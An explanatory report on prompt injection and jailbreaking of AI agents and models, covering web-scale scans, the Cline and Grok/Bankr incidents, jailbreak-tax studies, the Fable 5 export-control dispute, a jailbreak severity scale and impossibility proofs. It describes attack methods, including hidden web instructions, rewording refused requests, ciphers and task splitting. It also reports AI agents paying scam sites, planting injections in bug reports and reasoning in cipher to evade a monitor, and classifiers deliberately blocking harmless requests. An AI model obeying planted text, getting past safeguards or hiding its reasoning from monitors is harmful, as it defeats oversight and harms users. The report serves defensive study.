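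Zscaler tested the site on an agent that had a payment tool with no spending limit, but no real money. Four of the 26 models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other campaign used a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing AI systems to rank it as the genuine one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake site as genuine in one scenario, but no model did when it had the real site for comparison.

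Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although it measured them in a sandbox. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the amount the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. Card payments wouldn't show up in the wallet, so there could still be a few victims. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists financial losses as a result of the campaigns, but Zscaler reports none.

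### How much of the web is booby-trapped?

Two campaigns can't show how common such pages are. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. With two further sources, they found 15,387 injections in total.

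Nearly four in five came from the sites' own operators, and the main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. The most common wording is a request for random numbers, which would spoil the data of anyone using a model to copy the site. Thousands of others are copyright or privacy claims, or attempts to expose a bot by having it include a telltale phrase. Only 13 were attempts to steal data, and 48 promoted a job candidate, as in the recruiter's case.

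Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages with planted commands, in 5,200 trials. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when they also received its structure. A careful attacker would avoid wording that every filter recognises, so counting familiar phrases is a better guide to pranks and protests than to serious theft.

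Google did a similar scan and found that most matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to filter these out. The remaining pages were mostly experiments or pranks by individual website authors, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some contained commands to delete every file on the visitor's machine, though Google thought them unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it could still contain very few pages.

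In one attempt that Willison describes, an AI agent wrote the injection. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access for a hacking test, and some of them targeted real people and organisations. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, planted an injection in a bug report on GitHub, aimed at other coding agents. The institute says the agents' attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no harm.

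### Attacks for sale and a fivefold rise

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The article is based on *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, which sells email security. Proofpoint found advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that plant commands in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

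The calendar tool exploits software that adds invitations automatically, so an assistant summarising the calendar will read the planted command even if the victim hasn't accepted the meeting. In Proofpoint's example, the command is to upload financial data and then delete the prompt. Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental and doubts that one of the PDF versions would work as its seller intends. Proofpoint's evidence is what sellers offer, which doesn't show how many people have bought the tools or used them successfully.

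Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. Check Point also sells AI security, and the figure comes from its own monitoring. It is a median detection rate for each month, and the chart plots long and short prompts separately, so the 1% may be a share of the long ones only. Readers also can't calculate the number of attacks from a rate without knowing how many prompts the company examined.

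Check Point Research uses prompt length as a proxy for indirect injection, because planted commands usually arrive in long documents and web pages. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed broadly stable, which fits that interpretation. But the company also notes that prompts have grown longer as agents read more outside material, and longer prompts give a detector more text to misjudge. Even correct detections show only that injections were attempted, not that they succeeded.

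Legitimate businesses also plant commands. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. A single click could store a note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. Anyone who later got skewed advice would have had little reason to suspect that it was skewed.

### Two victims and a borderline case

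Cline, which makes a programming agent, used Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub and let Claude run commands. As Willison recounts, Adnan Khan found that anyone could make Claude install a malicious package by putting an instruction in a report's title. The sorting job couldn't access the credentials for publishing Cline's software, but it shared a store of files with the nightly release job, which could. An attacker could fill the store with junk to force out the genuine files, then add malicious ones for the release job to load.

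Khan reported the flaw privately, but Cline didn't deal with it promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of Cline's software. The tampered version added only a step that installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant. Cline has since withdrawn the release. The attacker could have done far more damage with the same access.

The other case involved Grok, the chatbot on X, and Bankr, a cryptocurrency trading service that automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, on 4 May 2026 an attacker asked Grok to translate a message from Morse code and pass it on to Bankr's bot. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $200,000, and the bot carried it out. The attacker had reportedly sent the wallet a membership token beforehand, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s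 crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* concludes that this had expanded the wallet's transfer privileges.

Grok had only translated a message, as asked. The costly mistake was in Bankr's system, which treated Grok's output as an authorised command. Zealynx, a security company, reports that Bankr's founder confirmed that an earlier version of the bot had blocked transfers triggered by Grok's replies, and that Bankr had removed the block before launch. The final loss is uncertain because, according to the AI Incident Database, linked funds later came back or moved into other assets. The database lists broad groups, such as holders of the token, as the injured parties, so even this case lacks a clearly identified person who lost money.

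A third incident definitely had victims, though it arguably didn't involve prompt injection. Hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison hardly counts this as prompt injection, because Meta had given the chatbot the power to hand over accounts. Even a model that distinguished perfectly between instructions and data could have made the same mistake, because the request came from the user it was meant to help.

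### Is the small toll reassuring?

People may be exaggerating the danger. The technique has been public since 2022, yet the known losses are tiny by the standards of cybercrime, and most prompt injections on the web are crude. Proofpoint concedes that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection is research and speculation. Newer models also resist it better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models. The models were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with an automatic check on the agent's actions switched on.

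Proofpoint speculates that the count is also low because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. A thief who can trick an employee out of a password doesn't have to find out which AI model the company uses or what it can access. Proofpoint expects more attacks as more AI systems become worth attacking.

Some losses could also be going undetected. The victim of an ordinary phishing email can often find the email afterwards, but an agent's user may see only a plausible summary, and the injected text may include an instruction for the agent to delete it. Few people would investigate a fraudulent charge as small as $3. A company that discovers a leak may never learn that an instruction planted in a document caused it.

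Small thefts and skewed recommendations can go undetected more easily than large thefts, because people tend to notice emptied accounts. The small amount of known harm is therefore reasonable evidence that there is no current wave of major thefts. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if companies gave agents more money and access.

David C has warned that prompt injection could later cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. That wave took more than a decade to peak, so we can't tell from four fairly quiet years whether the warning is a false alarm or the harm is still at an early stage. The comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because AI companies are already working on protection, unlike most early website owners.

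Rehberger worries that having so few known attacks encourages carelessness. Willison explains that Rehberger is borrowing Diane Vaughan's idea of "normalization of deviance", in which organisations that break safety rules without consequences come to think that breaking them is safe. People have partly blamed this kind of failure for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison predicted a comparable disaster for coding agents in 2026, and in August he still hoped to be proved wrong. The two known cases fit Rehberger's concern. Cline had received a warning about its flaw before the attack, and Bankr had built, then removed, the safeguard that would have stopped the theft.

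## How dangerous is a successful jailbreak?

A successful jailbreak makes an attacker more dangerous only if the answer they get is correct and they couldn't easily have found it elsewhere. Most attack success rates, including those reported by Wei and colleagues, don't measure either condition.

### Does a jailbroken model give good answers?

Only an expert can judge a bomb recipe, and even an expert can't tell whether the model would have produced a better one without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking without changing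 the sums. A control version used unicorns and magic potions to check whether odd vocabulary was causing mistakes.

They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model gets right before anyone makes it refuse. JailUtil is the share it gets right when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answers.

Across eight attacks, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. One of the largest losses came from PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 94% of a set of grade-school maths problems, but under PAIR it solved only about one in twelve, a 91% loss. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an AI answering forbidden questions, reduced accuracy very little. PAIR and a related attack called TAP got Claude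 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and the attacks tested on that model lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

An attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy (the "jailbreak tax"). In one case, a jailbroken model worked through a drug-smuggling calculation in detail but got 7 kilograms instead of 20. An attacker who couldn't do the calculation himself wouldn't have noticed the error.

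Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a much smaller tax on newer models. Working at Anthropic, they gave five Claude models harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, with and without each of 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real defences. Since an attacker would try several ways of asking, the researchers tried ten for each jailbreak and kept the best score. These are the results for the weakest model and for the strongest, Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to maximum:

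| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

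On average, Haiku lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss comes from the cloning test, and its average loss on the other four tests is about 3.5%. Even jailbroken, Opus beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, such as a list of chess moves or a string of emoji, and a model can't answer a question it can't decode. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku couldn't. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique from the UK AI Security Institute, avoids this problem because it puts a machine-generated string in front of the question and leaves the question unchanged. On the three models that had Anthropic's classifiers, it got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past them and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the latest classifier.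 Some complex ciphers did so more than half the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found attacks that barely reduced the model's performance, so the average loss depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. PAIR and TAP have one model rewrite the prompt for another, which can muddle the task. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates instead. They also kept the best of ten scores, which made the loss look smaller.

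Studies disagree on whether more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern in Llama models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference between the findings. A stronger model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but its extra ability may not help if the attack has damaged the question by rewriting it. Zhu and colleagues' best model also had plenty of time to reason before it answered.

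Jailbreaks may still make a model much less capable when an attacker gives it a whole job. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. When they used a cipher, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest in plain English, which a monitor would notice. So they told it to keep its reasoning and its messages to other agents in cipher. Across nine jailbreaks, its average score fell by 40%. The true figure could be higher, because the agent still lapsed into plain text much of the time, or lower, because a serious attacker would have adapted the jailbreaks to the job.

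Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. The evidence supports this advice for single questions, though both studies used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

### What attackers have done with models

The jailbreaks Google has reported from real attackers are much simpler than chess ciphers. One attacker asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into, and Gemini declined. He then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a kind of hacking competition, and got useful help. According to Google, he kept using this excuse for several weeks, including for phishing.

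Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while they looked for flaws in TP-Link devices. It also covers PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that gives Gemini a harmless persona to get past its filters, then uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the victim's screen. In a third case, criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google may have stopped them before they used it. Google is confident that they developed the exploit with AI but doesn't think the AI was Gemini, and the report doesn't establish that anyone had to jailbreak a model.

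Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more serious harm, in operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. He then built a search engine of people affiliated with a political movement. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang started with one stolen token and took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

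None of the hacking operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. AI made the work so much faster and cheaper that one person could do what used to take a team.

It's unclear from these cases how much jailbreaks contributed. Anthropic rarely explains how an attacker got past Claude's refusals, and some attackers may not have needed a jailbreak, because many steps in a hacking operation look like ordinary programming when requested one at a time. Claude did refuse some requests, such as when a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. He then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

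Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic can report only what it detects.

The same document describes another of the few known prompt injections with real victims. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the vendor's access keys for several companies' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. Anthropic doesn't name the vendor, so outsiders can't check this case as easily as Cline's or Bankr's.

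### Fable 5 goes offline

In June 2026, the US government treated a single reported jailbreak as a threat to national security. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone.

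The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they were in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

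Lutnick gave no reason in his letter but cited laws on civilian technology with intelligence uses, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials made the more specific claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone with access to Fable could have used the model that Anthropic was keeping for trusted partners.

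The officials also accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's reply the same day, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the technique as narrow. The company said it had seen the technique uncover a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases.

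Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Anthropic had privately shown the Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on technology. She believes she is the only outside expert who has read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had added. Fable refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output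 into scripts that tested the repairs.

She wrote on X, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She considers it ordinary defensive work, because defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day. She also argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls.

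The technique does count as a jailbreak under the usual definition, because Fable refused a task and then did much the same task when the researchers reworded it. Moussouris is judging the result, which was useful to defenders. The two views also describe the scripts differently, because a test that confirms a fix often has to trigger the flaw in the unpatched program. The same code can therefore be both a defender's test and a demonstration of an attack.

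Anthropic has used the word "jailbreak" inconsistently. In another dispute over Fable 5, it told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. Its later posts include a category of minor jailbreaks that give no such help.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the technique could do. The company named the models that matched Fable's results, and Moussouris, who says Anthropic isn't paying her, described the work in similar terms. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose the outside reader. Supporting the officials' claim would require evidence of Fable doing something that weaker models can't, and neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes any in the Amazon research. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment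 of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global's (2026) coverage of the hearing reports no technical findings from that assessment. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Ma's readers that, as a side effect, companies might become less willing to report weaknesses in their models to the government.

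### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the software notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which partly confirms Moussouris's warning.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards intervene. The change did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, though it may make it harder to develop the technique into something more dangerous.

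The extra false alarms widened what Anthropic calls a safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. Classifiers make mistakes, so one that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss some of them. Anthropic instead has its classifiers block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Fable already had a much wider margin at launch than earlier models. In biology, too, Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

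The margin also means that some blocked requests are harmless, so someone who rewords a request and gets through may receive only help that Anthropic would have been happy to give most people. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a universal jailbreak or a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a single dangerous behaviour. It classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

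The wider the margin of harmless requests a model refuses, the more harmless jailbreaks people can find. A regulator who counted jailbreaks without considering their harm would therefore penalise the most cautious company.

### A scale from 0 to 4

To distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, Anthropic has been drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft from Anthropic covers only hacking and scores each jailbreak on four axes:

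| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a big speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public, or very easy to find |

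The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think it is too low, for example because a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

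Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose that in December 2021 someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw, and no other tool could have found it. The capability gain would have been high, and the assessor would have gone on to score the other axes. A technique that found only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, but the assessor could still raise the final level because the draft allows this for a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software.

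If the same jailbreak produced the same output today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scoring would end at level 0, even if the jailbreak worked on the first try and thousands of people were sharing it.

The Amazon technique's score on this scale depends almost entirely on the first axis. "Fix this code" is about as easy to discover as a jailbreak can be, and people can ask it about any program. If weaker models can do everything that Amazon got Fable to do, the gain is zero, and the technique's ease of discovery and breadth don't matter. If the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities, it belongs near the top of the scale. The draft wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it identifies the test that could have, which is to give the same code to weaker models and compare the results.

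### Who sets the baseline?

Capability gain depends on what the attacker could already do, so whoever chooses the comparison has a lot of influence over the score. In the Fable case, Anthropic chose the comparison, and five of the eight models it names as able to write the exploit demonstration are its own.

Including a company's earlier models in the baseline makes sense when deciding whether to recall one model, because taking Fable away from attackers achieves little if Opus 4.8 gives them the same help. But the scale measures only what one jailbreak adds, so it can miss a gradual increase across releases. If a company releases five models, each slightly better at hacking than the last, a jailbreak of any one of them might score close to zero because the previous model is already in the baseline, even though the five releases together have made attackers much more capable.

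The comparison also depends on whether the other models have to be jailbroken first. In its June statement, Anthropic used the stricter test, counting only what other public models would do without a jailbreak. If the baseline included jailbroken models, any company could excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to another company's.

Deciding what counts as a gain is also difficult. The draft gives the top score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, and less weight to those that help only novices. Yet the hacking operations in Anthropic's threat report used familiar techniques, and AI mattered because it let small groups and individuals use them quickly against many victims. A jailbreak that helped an amateur do this might score low if the assessor looked only for new knowledge. That report measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, which would suit the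 severity scale better.

An outside assessor could set the baseline in advance by keeping a list of hacking tasks and recording which ones widely available models can do. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious candidate, since it already tests models before release. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the center belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so it would need to publish its reasoning for either side to trust the result.

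### When open-weight models catch up

Moussouris expects many foreign models and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to match Fable and Mythos within months. Export controls on Anthropic can't restrict Chinese models, and Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Reuters it was still unclear how Washington would handle ones that are equally dangerous and have fewer safeguards.

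Once such a model is available, even a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker no new hacking ability, so the scale would rate it 0. That rating would be fair for the jailbreak but misleading about the danger, because the scale gives the same 0 to an old flaw like Log4Shell. Log4Shell is a mild threat today partly because attackers can find it without AI, and partly because defenders have had years to detect and fix it. A new open-weight model would give attackers the hacking ability immediately, while the flaws it could find might still be unfixed.

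Fable's wide safety margin would also be harder to justify, because attackers could switch to the downloadable model and the refusals would mainly inconvenience defenders who had stayed with Fable. This is consistent with Anthropic's own policy, which is that Fable should find and fix vulnerabilities that many other models can already find.

Until then, the safeguards give defenders with access to Mythos time to look for flaws and repair them before attackers have an equally good tool, so a few months' delay could prevent real damage. The same delay helps less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than issuing a software update. A biological version of the scale would also need a different rule for zero capability gain, since instructions for making a pathogen are no less deadly when everyone can get them.

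## Is this a fundamental limitation of language models?

People who call prompt injection or jailbreaking unsolvable may mean that no current model resists every attack, that nobody can guarantee that any model with the current design will resist them all, or that no agent of any design could resist them all if its job requires it to take guidance from what it reads. The first claim rests on tests and the other two rest on mathematical arguments, but people often cite evidence for one claim in support of another.

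Tests support the claim about present models as far as tests can. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it tried. FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, but other people have found what Anthropic calls minor jailbreaks of Fable 5. Even if a future model survived everything that anyone tried on it, that wouldn't show that it resists every attack, because there are far too many possible texts to test. Only a proof could show that, so it matters whether such a proof is possible.

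### One request, many spellings

The most direct argument that it isn't possible comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. It concerns a model's control decisions, which are whether to refuse, use a tool, switch to another policy or write to memory. These decisions may depend on what an untrusted text means but not on how someone has written it. Let s be the trusted instructions, let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and let D be the model's probabilities for each control decision. The property requires that:

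D(s, u) = D(s, u′) whenever u and u′ mean the same

A model with this property may answer a question about bread and refuse one about poison. But if it refuses the poison question in English, it must also refuse it when the question is encoded in Base64 or followed by a string of nonsense. Real models have failed in both cases. Wei and colleagues got answers from GPT-4 by encoding requests in Base64, and Pant and colleagues cite a 2023 attack in which a program searched for meaningless strings that turned refusals into answers.

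Their explanation of why training can't cure this begins with the question of whether a model can tell where a text came from. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text was trusted or untrusted. If the two are equally common, even the best possible guesser will be wrong with probability:

P = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations for trusted and untrusted text. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The guesser picks whichever source makes the representation more likely, so he makes mistakes only where the distributions overlap. If they are identical, TV is 0 and he is wrong half the time, and if they never overlap, TV is 1 and he is never wrong. With TV = 0.98, P is (1 − 0.98) / 2 = 0.01, or one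 mistake in a hundred guesses.

Pant and colleagues think there is some overlap between system prompts and other input, because a word such as "write" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it comes from a system prompt or a stranger's email. They compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on how the model divides text into tokens.

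They then turn to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of its input. At each layer, the model updates the hidden state at the position where it is about to write, by adding up information from the earlier positions. Pant and colleagues split that sum by source:

update = Σ<sub>trusted</sub> α<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>untrusted</sub> α<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>

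Here v<sub>j</sub> is the information from position j and α<sub>j</sub> is the weight the model gives it. To summarise a web page, a model has to give outside text some weight, and the page then contributes to the same hidden state that determines whether the model uses a tool.

Developers can train a model not to let outside text influence it in the wrong way. But people can express the same meaning in endless ways, and training can include only some of them, so a model that behaves well on the training examples may still fail on a new one. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control, and that perfect prevention of prompt injection is therefore impossible with this design.

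### Does the proof show that much?

The formula sets no minimum for the error. If TV were 0.9998, the guesser would be wrong once in ten thousand times, and Pant and colleagues don't estimate TV for any model. But a small average error would understate the risk, because attackers look for texts in the overlap, where the guesser does worst. A second version of the formula accounts for this by using the smallest TV that an attacker with a given budget can achieve, but nobody has estimated that either.

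The overlap is also less certain than the word counts suggest. The word "write" starts out as the same numbers everywhere, but after a few layers its hidden state depends on the words and role labels before it, so overlap between single tokens doesn't show overlap in context. For hidden states in context, which are the ones that affect decisions, Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap. They argue that a model that separated them completely couldn't process a user's text in the same space as its instructions. This doesn't follow, because a model could reserve one number in each hidden state for the source of the text and use the others for its meaning.

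They compared the average hidden states of 300 texts from system prompts and 300 from users at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. But this statistic doesn't convert into total variation distance (TV), and it can be low for two distributions that lie close together without overlapping. The two sets of texts differed in subject as well as source.

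Ye and colleagues' role probes are better evidence of overlap, because forged reasoning got a higher "reasoning" score than the model's own reasoning. Even this isn't conclusive, since a simple probe may miss a difference that a better one would detect.

The last step of the proof has a gap. Pant and colleagues argue correctly that success on the training examples doesn't guarantee success on a new one, but they then conclude that the model fails on the new one. Nobody has tested a pocket calculator on every sum, but engineers trust it because they can inspect the circuit and prove what it does. They can't yet do that for a large language model, but the theorem doesn't show that they never will.

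Semantic-faithful control is also not quite the same as resistance to injection. Suppose the recruiter's model approved every candidate whose CV contained an instruction to approve them, however it was worded. The model's decisions would depend only on what the CV meant, so it would have perfect semantic-faithful control and still be open to prompt injection. Conversely, a model that refused an innocent question because it was encoded in Base64 would lack semantic-faithful control, but that failure wouldn't help an attacker.

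Pant and colleagues tried five known kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The length and tone of the answers changed, which suggests that the planted text affected the models. The researchers concede, however, that this doesn't violate their property. They also exclude designs that enforce separation, such as having ordinary software decide whether the model may use a tool.

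A more modest claim still holds. Nobody can certify, through training and testing or any other known method, that a model of the present design will resist every injection. David C reached much the same view without the mathematics.

### Can a filter catch everything?

A developer who can't trust the model might surround it with filters. Most proofs about filters concern jailbreaks. One of the earliest, in *LLM Censorship* by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's text what the program will do. No filter can therefore recognise every malicious program that a user might send or request. Strictly, the theorem applies to ideal computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but makers of antivirus software face a practical version of the same problem.

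The next argument works for texts of limited length. A user can give the model a cipher and ask it to encrypt its answer. An encrypted recipe for a poison is as dangerous as a plain one if the user has the key. Any innocent-looking output could be the encrypted form of a harmful one, and the filter has no record of which ciphers the user knows, so it would have to block everything to be certain of catching every harmful output.

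The riddle in which food flavourings stood for chemicals was a real case of this. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that check the question and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also assume the model can apply the cipher correctly, but the models in Zhu and colleagues' tests were much less accurate with complex ciphers.

A user can avoid ciphers by splitting a forbidden task into harmless parts, requesting each in a separate conversation and combining the answers. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. In the most extreme version, the filter allows only two possible outputs. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then extracts a forbidden text one digit at a time.

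A filter that judges each conversation separately can't stop a user from collecting harmful information in harmless parts across several conversations. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, and someone who knows that may not need the model. If the parts are as small as single letters, the user must already know the whole answer. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, controlling who may use a model and monitoring what they do with it. A company that looked at a user's conversations together might notice them collecting the parts.

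### A puzzle that takes too long

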